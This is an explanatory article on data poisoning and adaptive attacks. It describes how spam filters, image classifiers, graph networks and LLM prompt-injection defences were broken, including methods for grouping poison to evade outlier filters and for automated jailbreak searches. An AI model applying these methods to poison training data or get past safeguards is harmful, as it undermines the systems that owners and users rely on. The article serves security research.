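# Do published data-poisoning defences survive adaptive attacks?

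## What does it mean for an attack to adapt to a poisoning defence?

A machine-learning model is trained by an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when researchers used them against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Papers that propose defences often report near-complete protection, but usually only against attacks that had already been published. An attacker who has read the defence paper can design a new attack that the defence was not tested against.

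*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), for example, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure. An organisation that runs it will retrain it regularly, say weekly, on the mail its staff have received. The attackers in this scenario have no access to the filter, but they can send email and choose the words in it. Because their emails really are spam, they enter the training set labelled "spam".

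Let $p$ be the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain a given word, and $q$ the share of the legitimate messages that contain it. The raw spam score of the word is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

In an invented example, a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a spam score of 0.09. Adding 101 spam messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.68, so the filter becomes more likely to mark an ordinary invoice as spam. Nelson and colleagues put an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words into each attack message, which raised the scores of most of the victim's vocabulary. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. They note that the attack messages are very long, and that when they made up 2% of the messages, they supplied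 about seven times as many words as all the original mail.

### What the poisoner wants

The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate attack, which aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. The attacker hopes the victim will give up and switch off the filter. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants the victim to miss a rival's bid, and so sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Adding 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of their words correctly.

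A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic case, a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a yellow sticker on it. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the sticker to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to the wrong class. The model still reads normal signs correctly, so the usual test on held-out data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

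A person who looks through the data may notice wrong labels, so in a clean-label attack every altered example keeps its correct label. The spam attack already has this property, but it is harder to achieve with images. One method that Cinà and colleagues describe alters a picture of a parrot until the network's internal representation of it matches that of a picture of one particular dog. The changes are faint enough that a person still sees a parrot. A model trained on the altered picture then classifies that dog as a parrot. The attack fails if the victim also retrains the part of the network that computes the representations, because the two pictures' representations then move apart.

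### Where a defence can act

A defender can act before, during or after training. Before training, the defender filters the data, usually by removing examples that look unlike others of their class. The reasoning, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that a poisoned example has to be unusual to change the model. Filtering requires access to the data, and sometimes a second dataset that the defender knows to be clean. During training, the defender limits how much any single example can change the model, for instance by capping the size of the adjustment (the gradient) that each example causes, on the theory that poisoned examples cause larger adjustments than clean ones. This requires control of the training run, so a customer who pays someone else to train the model can't do it.

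After training, the defender can examine the finished model, try to repair it, or screen its inputs. One well-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a change to the input that makes the model classify, say, dogs as parrots. In a clean model, the search finds a scattered change across almost all the pixels. In a model with a simple backdoor, it tends to find the sticker. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Filtering before training and combinations of stages together made up less than 5%. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) divides defences more finely, into model inspection, model cleaning and trigger reconstruction, but the stage matters most here because it determines what the defender can see and change.

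Nearly every defence of this sort assumes something about what poison looks like, such as that it stands apart from its class, that it strongly influences training, or that its trigger is compact. The assumption may be true of the attacks known when the defence was designed, but a later attacker can try to make poison that violates it. However, Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker who shrinks the alterations to get past a filter also weakens their effect on the classifier. A defence that an attacker can evade only by giving up most of the damage is still worth having, but only an experiment can show how much the attacker has to give up.

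### How to read a published score

Poisoning studies commonly use three measures. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Abad and colleagues found that backdoor papers usually set it at 1% or 5%, and ran their own tests at rates from 0.5% to 20%. Some papers divide by the clean data alone, so their 3% is 2.9% of the whole, and the spam case shows that counting messages can give a very different rate from counting words. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, that means the share of inputs containing the trigger that activate the backdoor. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

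A reader needs both the attack's success rate and the model's clean accuracy to judge a defence. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, some defences sharply reduced the success rate of a hard clean-label backdoor, but only by cutting clean accuracy to single digits. Indiscriminate attacks have no separate success rate, so the model's error on ordinary test data measures their success.

None of these numbers means much without a threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker knows, controls and can spend. Let $T$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let $A$ be the handful that the defence's authors actually ran. Write $s(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ with the defence in place. Everything in $A$ is also in $T$, so

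$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

A defence's robustness is $1 - \max s$, where $s$ is an attack's success rate and the maximum is over all permitted attacks. A published score takes the maximum over only the attacks tried, which may not include the strongest, so it is an upper bound on the defence's true robustness.

In a hypothetical example, a team tests its defence against five known attacks at a poison rate of 1% and gets success rates of 2%, 3%, 1%, 4% and 2%. It reports 96% protection, which is the claimed robustness. Someone then builds a sixth attack within the same limits, and it succeeds 70% of the time. The measured robustness, meaning the protection left under the strongest attack tried so far within the threat model, drops to 30%. A seventh attack that succeeds 15% of the time leaves it at 30%, because weaker attacks can't raise the figure. Even 30% is only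 an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. The mean success rate over the first six attacks is under 14%, which obscures the 70% result, and adding more weak attacks could reduce the mean further.

The inequality is mathematically trivial, but it puts a difficult burden of proof on the defender. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while a critic needs only one that does. Testing a sample of known attacks does not help much, because the sample is likely to miss the worst case. Only a proof covers all of $T$ at once, and a certified defence supplies one within a stated limit.

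For targeted attacks, the same experiments give a tighter bound if we take the best attack for each target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two attacks each succeed on a different half of the targets. An attacker who can test both in advance and pick the right one for each target succeeds 100% of the time, compared with 50% for either attack alone. This calculation is fair only if the attacker prepares a new poisoned set for each target. An indiscriminate attacker contributes to a single training set, so they have to choose one attack for all test inputs.

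Critics must also stay within the threat model's limits. An attack that needs to poison 10% of the training data does not refute a claim about 1%, though it is worth knowing about. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the limits should cover the effort an attack takes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) would include computing effort and pipeline complexity in the threat model, since both constrain real attackers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to artificial caps on computation, because a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to beat instead of one. The two positions are closer than they look, since a threat model can reasonably include a budget that describes some actual attacker, but not one that happens to fall just short of what a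 working attack needs.

### What the attacker may know

A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence under test. Athalye and colleagues (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. Testing against fixed attacks has some use, because many real poisoners will be lazy or short of money, and a simple ready-made trigger is easy and inexpensive to use. But a defence that people rely on will eventually face an attacker who has read about it. Carlini and colleagues treat success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that provides no evidence about later attacks.

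The assumption that the attacker knows the design comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after a work of 1883. A system should stay secure even when everything about its construction is public. Designs leak, and academic defences are published anyway. The principle does allow secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. A cipher's key meets both conditions. In poisoning, a random seed that decides how a defender splits up the training data might also meet them, if the defender draws a fresh one for each run. The rule by which a filter rejects examples does not, because replacing it means inventing a new defence.

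Knowing the defence, controlling the training and seeing the finished model are three different things. NIST's taxonomy separates knowledge from capabilities, which include control over training data, labels, the model itself and its source code, as well as query access to the model. The spam sender may have read every line of SpamBayes, but he contributes only 1% of the messages and never sees the trained filter. A contractor who trains a model for a client has all of these capabilities, and the client's staff never run the filter they would have applied before training.

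The common label "white-box" blurs the difference between knowing how a defence works and knowing the victim's data. NIST uses it for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and counts adaptive attacks as the white-box case in which one explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defence. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of a simple type of classifier, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave their attacker the victim's training data. They admitted that this was generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave the attacker the training procedure, the clean training data and the test set, arguing that a defender should want to be safe even from someone who has them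 all. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it means that readers should check what knowledge a reported attack needed. The defence has failed by Kerckhoffs's standard if knowing its design was enough to break it, but if the attack also needed the victim's exact data, the failure holds only for threat models that give the attacker that data.

### Who moves first

Much of the thinking about adaptive attacks developed from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters slightly to make a trained model err. In that setting, the defender commits to a model first, and the attacker can then probe it, see what fails and try again. A poisoner has to commit to the poisoned data before the defender filters, trains and inspects, and may never learn whether the attack worked. To adapt to a poisoning defence, the attacker therefore has to work out in advance what the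 defence will do to the poison.

Koh and colleagues write this down as a game. The attacker picks a set of poisoned points $P$ to add to the clean data $C$. The defender fits a filter to the mixture, discards what the filter rejects, and trains on the rest. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{P}\ \text{error}\big(\hat\theta(P)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(P) = \text{train}\big(\text{filter}_{C \cup P}(C \cup P)\big),$$

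where the size of $P$ may not exceed the poison rate and $\hat\theta(P)$ stands for the model that comes out at the end. The subscript on the filter matters. The defender computes the filter's idea of normal from data that already contain the poison, so the attacker can shift the yardstick along with the thing it measures. A filter that discards points with no close neighbours will keep a few poisoned points if the attacker places them next to one another. The attacks from earlier papers that Koh and colleagues tried had no such foresight, and the filters stopped all of them.

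Anticipating the defence takes a lot of computation, however, because the attacker has to run the whole defence and train a model to judge each candidate set of poison. Koh and colleagues could not solve the problem exactly, so they developed approximations. When researchers report that an adaptive attack on their own defence failed, the defence may therefore be strong, or their search for effective poison may have been poor. Someone evaluating a model that is already trained faces the same doubt, but can at least repeat the attack with little computation.

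It can look as if the defender, who acts on the data last, should have the upper hand. Write $L(D,P)$ for the damage when defence $D$ meets poison $P$. Then

$$\max_P \min_D L(D,P) \;\le\; \min_D \max_P L(D,P).$$

On the left-hand side the defender chooses the defence after the poison is in place, and on the right-hand side before. Choosing later never hurts the defender. A published defence that people use unchanged belongs on the right, because its design was fixed before the attacker started work, even though the program runs on the data afterwards. To benefit from choosing later, the defender must be able to change the method once the data have arrived. The defender must also be able to tell which method is working, which is hard without knowing what the poison is for, or whether there is any.

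### Poisoning one's own pictures

In one well-studied case, the party that trains the model has both advantages. Companies scrape photographs from the web to build facial recognition systems, and several researchers have proposed that people poison their own pictures with nearly invisible changes before posting them. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) already records this use. A model trained on the altered pictures should associate the person with features that are absent from unaltered photographs, and so fail to recognise them in the street. In poisoning terms, the person who wants privacy is the attacker and the company that scrapes the pictures is the defender.

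The reported protection can be impressive. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that a model was 8% accurate at recognising the people whose pictures had been altered. But this figure holds only for the training methods used in the experiment. The inequality applies here with the roles swapped, so protection against a few trainers is an upper bound on protection against all of them. Because faces change slowly, a picture altered today may still be useful for training years later, so the protection also has to work against methods that do not exist yet.

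Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two such tools, LowKey and Fawkes, the second of which had over 500,000 downloads. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities and treated 20 of them, one at a time, as a user who alters every picture posted online. The tools worked against an ordinary recognition model, which had an error rate of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for everyone else. The researchers then adapted the model to the tools. Because both tools were public, the researchers could run them on their own collection of faces and train a model to give the altered and unaltered pictures of each person the same identity. With that model, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average user. A separate detector picked out altered pictures with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, so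 a trainer could also discard those pictures or single out the people who had posted them.

A trainer who knew nothing about the tools could get much the same result by waiting for newer models. The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only the model it was built against. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its own target model and worked well against several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, a recognition method published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a model that the researchers adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. Users could not catch up by switching tools, either. When half of a person's pictures carried the old Fawkes alteration and half the new one, the error rate of the new version's target model fell from 100% to 6%.

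This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that an arms race is possible here. They replace the usual one-shot game with a game played in rounds, in which the trainer keeps everything collected so far. Once the trainer has a method that resists the alterations of past rounds, it can train on the old pictures and ignore the new ones. The person in the pictures cannot alter the old ones again. In their experiments, a single unaltered picture among the altered ones was enough to break the protection. They concede that secret randomness, different for each user, might stop a trainer from learning the alteration by running the tool. Nobody had built a tool that way, though, and it would do nothing against a trainer who waits. The experiments used curated photographs and one protected user at a time, which probably makes the trainer look slightly more successful than it would otherwise be. The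 main argument doesn't depend on those conditions, because it rests on the person having to alter the pictures before the trainer settles on a method.

An ordinary defender has the same advantage to a lesser degree. A company that keeps its training data can clean it again when a better filter appears and train a new model. But by then the old model may have been in use for a year, and the attacker may already have what he wanted.

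## What did adversarial robustness research find when it re-tested its defences?

An attacker can turn a photograph of a cat into an adversarial example by changing the pixels, too little for a person to notice, until the model answers "truck". To find the right changes, the attacker usually follows the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Write $L(x,y)$ for the model's error on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. A gradient-based attack repeats the step

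$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and Proj pulls the picture back whenever it has drifted further from the original than the threat model allows. Many papers use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Within that limit, the attack takes an ordinary network from about 95% accuracy to roughly zero.

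Many published defences appeared to stop such attacks. Other researchers then re-tested these defences in batches, and their results show what can happen when someone designs an attack for a particular defence.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues tested defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included all nine that claimed, without offering a proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. They left out two that offered proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without access. Seven of the nine defences hid the gradient, making it useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model in each defence's own paper.

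One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the model's prediction, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. The resulting directions are slightly wrong, but they are good enough for the attack to work over many steps.

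Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy under attack of 50% on its own and 80% when combined with adversarial training, in which an attack generates adversarial examples throughout training and the model learns from them. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. The training examples for the combined defence came from a weak attack, and the model had learned to resist only that attack.

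The original paper's results already showed that its designers' attack was flawed. Adversarial examples made on a different model and then used against the defended one reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, with full access to the defended model, reduced it only to 80%. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker worse off, so the attack with full access should have reduced accuracy at least as much.

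Randomness can hide the gradient too. Another defence resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and dismissed an attack over many more random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten. PixelDefend cleans each picture with a second network before classifying it, a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and considered an attack through the whole computation too difficult. Athalye and colleagues used a simple approximation of the cleaning step to compute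 the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%.

Both defences that did not hide the gradient used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what either paper had reported. The reported accuracy was modest, however, at 47% for one model at the usual perturbation limit and about 15% for the other at half that limit.

Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack also requires the attacker to start after the designers have completely specified the defence. If the designers then patch it, they need a new attack that accounts for the patch. By this definition, a paper that borrows an attack that broke an earlier defence has not yet done an adaptive test.

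### Defences whose authors had tried to break them

The share of defence papers that tested their own defences with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and weakened all thirteen. Twelve of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. At least three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive test, which makes the result slightly less striking, but most of the teams had tried to break their own defence, failed, and concluded that it was strong.

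Tramèr and colleagues expected one of these defences to survive because it looked well tested. It adds ten detectors to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, one for each class. When the classifier labels a picture "dog", the dog detector scores it, and the system rejects the picture if the score is too low. To get a picture of a cat accepted under a wrong label, an attacker therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector for that label.

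Write $h_i(x')$ for the score that detector $i$ gives the altered picture $x'$, and $y$ for the true class. The designers' own attack first changed the picture until the classifier erred, and then tried to increase

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x').$$

The attack tries to maximise a formula, which is the highest score from any of the wrong detectors. Suppose the classifier now labels the picture "dog" but the truck detector gives the highest score. The attack keeps changing the picture to raise the truck detector's score. The system uses only the dog detector, which still rejects the picture, and the experiment counts this as a success for the defence. Even a perfect search could fail this way, because a higher value of the formula does not mean the attack is closer to working.

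Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class $t$ in advance, changed the picture until the classifier labelled it $t$, and then increased only $h_t(x')$. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence drops the classifier and picks the class with the highest detector score. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they think these figures are close to the true ones.

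Other designers had made different mistakes. The table gives results from Tramèr and colleagues for five of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack | What the designers' attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The gradient is valid only in a tiny region, so the attacker has to average it over a wider one |
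| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Needless logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% (42.5% with no defence) | It averaged the results of several failed attacks, when it should have averaged the gradient at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | It did not average over the random masks that the defence applies |
| Class detectors, second version | 55% | 37% | It pursued a goal that does not match a successful attack |

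Some defences could be broken without any insight into how they worked. One method, which trains several networks to disagree with one another, had been tested with attacks of only ten steps. Its reported accuracy was 48% at a smaller limit on pixel changes. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and then adding one of a different kind brought it to 0%.

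All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but they chose their cases to be instructive, so the result doesn't estimate how many published defences fail. They reported every defence they had selected and used only techniques that were already well known, so the designers could have found the same attacks. They recommend simple attacks partly because it is easier to see why a simple one has failed. They also conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

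These attackers could see everything inside the model, which a real attacker often can't. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including four of the thirteen, against attackers without that access. The adaptive attacker sends training pictures to the defended model, records its answers, trains a copy on them, and looks for adversarial examples on the copy. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%, so most were still weak when the attacker couldn't see inside the model. But this attacker could still query the finished model, which someone who poisons data before training can't do.

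### Graphs, where some of the attacks came before training

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) re-tested defences in a field where poisoning is a standard threat. A graph neural network classifies the items in a network, such as scientific papers by topic, using each item's own features and those of the items linked to it. The attacker adds or removes links, which is poisoning if done before training and the graph version of an adversarial example if done afterwards.

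They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they sorted the defences into categories and picked seven to attack, usually the most cited of their kind. They tuned each defence to be as robust as they could make it, because many did badly with their designers' recommended settings. Their attackers knew the model, its parameters and all the data.

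Across changes made before and after training, the custom attacks lowered robustness by an average of 40% compared with a fixed attack that Mujkanovic and colleagues ran themselves. They expected this fixed attack to be slightly stronger than the usual ones, so the gap between published and measured robustness may be larger than 40%.

The defences did just as badly against poisoning alone. Each model's score compares its accuracy, as the attacker changes more and more links, with that of a model that ignores links. A score of 0 means no better than ignoring the links, and 1 means perfect accuracy. On Cora ML, a network of scientific papers, the undefended model scored 0.10 under the strongest poisoning attack against it. Six of the seven defences scored between 0.10 and 0.13, and the other, SVD-GCN, scored 0.02. When the attacker changed only 2.5% of the links before training, SVD-GCN's accuracy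 was 24%.

SVD-GCN simplifies the network of links before training and keeps only its broad structure, because an earlier attack had mostly disturbed the fine detail. Mujkanovic and colleagues worked out which new links would survive this simplification. In practice, these were links to items that already had many. SVD-GCN's designers had also tried an adaptive attack, but it did less damage, even though it could set links to fractional values when a real link can only be present or absent.

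SVD-GCN also provides the strongest argument for designing attacks by hand. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested it on the poisoned graphs they had made for the other models, it never scored below 0.14, which was better than the undefended model's 0.10. A researcher who tested SVD-GCN only against these attacks, varied as they were, would have declared it a modest success.

A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, which removes links between dissimilar items, and three days for SVD-GCN. ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up set of links while it trains, required a series of adjustments to the attack. At first the poison worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and real attackers can't count on that. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by designing the poison against several models trained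 with different seeds, picking one at random at each step. Athalye and colleagues had dealt with random resizing in much the same way.

### Language models, and attacks that run by themselves

Language models brought new defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and many of the defences' designers went back to testing against fixed lists of attacks. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model helps with something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for a user. Neither attack involves training data, but both let an attacker keep trying against a finished model.

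Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Two of the defences reword the model's instructions, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request at the end. A standard list of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate detector programs did slightly better: three of the four let through more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. The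 success rates are not comparable across defences, because the researchers used each paper's own test where they could.

Attacks on a defence called MELON give a rough idea of how much knowing the design helps an attacker. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of hidden instructions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and code. In this case, persistent searching accounted for most of the success, and knowing the design added about 19 percentage points.

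Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on two small models, and every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. On one model, extra training had cut the original attack's success rate from 56% to 12%, but the adapted attack brought it back above 50%. Their attackers had full access to the model and the defence.

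The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is now partly out of date. Nasr and colleagues used the same few general methods against all twelve defences. In one, a language model proposes an attack, receives a score and tries again, and further training rewards it for attempts that score well. In another, one language model rewrites the most promising attempts while a second comments on them. Neither method needs a person to invent the wording.

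The researchers still had to choose which method to use on each defence, and for the method that relies on further training they wrote a separate scoring rule for each defence. Zhan and colleagues likewise chose a variant of an existing attack to suit each defence. The designers of the class detectors got these decisions wrong, and an automated search with a bad scoring rule would have failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because only one of the hundreds of people had to succeed.

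This was the position in October 2025. None of these experiments tested whether an AI agent could design the whole attack, including the scoring rule, from a defence paper. Agents built on newer models might be able to, in which case the 69% figure understates what automation can now do.

### What carries over to poisoning

Someone testing a poisoning defence can make almost the same mistakes as those designers, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping the search for an attack too early, or ignoring the defence's randomness. A sharp cut-off, such as a filter that keeps or discards each example, can hide the gradient from a poisoner, as thermometer encoding hid it from other attackers. Replacing the sharp step with a smooth one during the search, then testing the attack on the real defence, worked against SVD-GCN.

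Searching for a poisoning attack takes much more computation than searching for an adversarial example, because a poisoner has to train a new model to test each candidate exactly. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All computed two million gradients (20,000 at each of 100 steps) on a model that was already trained. Two million training runs of one minute each would take almost four years.

Poisoners therefore take shortcuts, two of which Mujkanovic and colleagues describe. The attacker can find changes that fool a model already trained on clean data, then make them in the training data and hope they still work after retraining. Or the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole training process to estimate how a change in the data would alter the finished model. On graphs, the second method almost always did more damage. It was feasible because the models were small, but the experiments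 on two of the seven defences were still likely to need several days on a graphics processor. Most of the defences were themselves too slow for larger graphs.

The poisoner also gets less feedback. The search that beat MELON 76% of the time used no knowledge of its design, but it could test one attack after another until something worked. A poisoner who can't rehearse on a copy of the victim's system can't test attacks this way, and so has to rely more on knowing the defence's design.

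This makes poisoning harder in practice. But researchers who re-test a poisoning defence can also make far fewer attempts than those who attacked image classifiers, so they are more likely to miss the strongest attack. A better-funded attacker, or a method that approximates training with less compute, could still break a defence that survived their tests.

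## Do filters for unusual training data hold up?

A filter for unusual training data scores each example by how strange it looks and removes those with the highest scores before training, on the assumption that poison has to be unusual to work. Koh and colleagues picked five filters covering a broad range of methods and designed attacks to get past all of them.

Their models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example, such as the number of times a word occurs in an email, by a weight. It adds up the results, and the answer depends on whether the total is positive or negative. Koh and colleagues mostly used the support vector machine, for which training means finding the weights with the lowest average hinge loss,

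$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. If spam is $+1$, a spam message with a total of 2 has a loss of 0, and one with a total of −3 has a loss of 4.

The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, while each filter removed 5% of each class. If the attacker divided the poisoned examples evenly between the classes, a filter that ranked them as the most unusual would remove them all.

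### Five ways to score an example

| Filter | Score of an example | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | An example far from the centre of its class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})\cdot(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | An example far from its centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Training loss | $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$ | An example that a model trained on the unfiltered data fits badly |
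| Singular-value decomposition | $\lVert x-VV^{\top}x\rVert$ | An example that the main patterns in the data don't account for |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | An example with few others nearby |

The centres $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the averages of the two classes, including any poison. If the centres are at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, two examples of the first class at $(0,3)$ and $(3,0)$ both have a distance score of 3. The first has a slab score of 0, because it is level with its own centre along the line between the centres. The second has a slab score of 12, because it lies three quarters of the way to the other centre. Unlike the distance filter, the slab filter therefore ignores differences that have little to do with telling the classes apart.

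Singular-value decomposition is a standard way to find the directions that account for most of a dataset. The matrix $V$ holds these directions, and the score is the length of the part of an example that they don't capture. Koh and colleagues kept the fewest directions that account for 95% of the data's total squared length.

### Poison in tight groups

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. It scores each email by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour and flags those with high scores. Suppose a typical email scores 2. If an attacker adds one poisoned email at a distance of at least 10 from every other email, it scores at least 10 and the filter flags it. If the attacker adds six identical copies instead, each has five others at a distance of 0, so all six get the lowest possible score and the filter keeps them. Five copies would not be enough, because each would have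 only four others beside it. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, so an attacker limited to adding 3% can add 124, many more than the six needed.

Grouping also helps poisoned points evade two of the other filters. A large enough group becomes one of the main patterns in the data, so singular-value decomposition captures it. The loss filter scores examples with a model trained on the poisoned data, and fitting sixty identical points lowers that model's training loss far more than fitting one.

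Koh and colleagues proved that grouped poison can do as much damage as poison spread over many places, at least for two-class support vector machines and for logistic regression, a similar linear model. An attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned points can produce the same model with copies of just two, one in each class, without using more points in total.

The support vector machine shows why. Every example with a loss above 0 pulls the weights in the direction $yx$, and only the sum of the pulls matters. Ten such points from one class therefore have the same total pull as ten copies of their average. The average also gets past the filter if the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its points. Every filter in the table accepts a convex region except nearest neighbours, which the copies evade anyway. The proof assumes that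 the accepted region stays fixed. In practice, it shifts a little when the attacker replaces the points with copies, but usually in the attacker's favour.

A defender could respond by deleting exact duplicates. The attacker can get round that by adding a little random noise to each copy.

### Filters as constraints

Grouping does not fool the distance and slab filters, which measure from the class centres. If a class has 2,000 clean emails and the attacker adds 60, all at a distance $R$ from the centre, the centre moves by only 60/2,060 of $R$, or about 3%. But a filter that barely moves is easy to predict. The attacker can work out from the clean data which points the filter will accept, then search among them for the most damaging poison:

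$$\max_{P\subseteq F}\ L_{\text{test}}\big(\hat\theta(P)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the set of accepted points, $\hat\theta(P)$ is again the trained model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on the test data. One way to search is to move each poisoned point in the direction that raises the test loss, and return it to the nearest accepted point whenever it leaves $F$.

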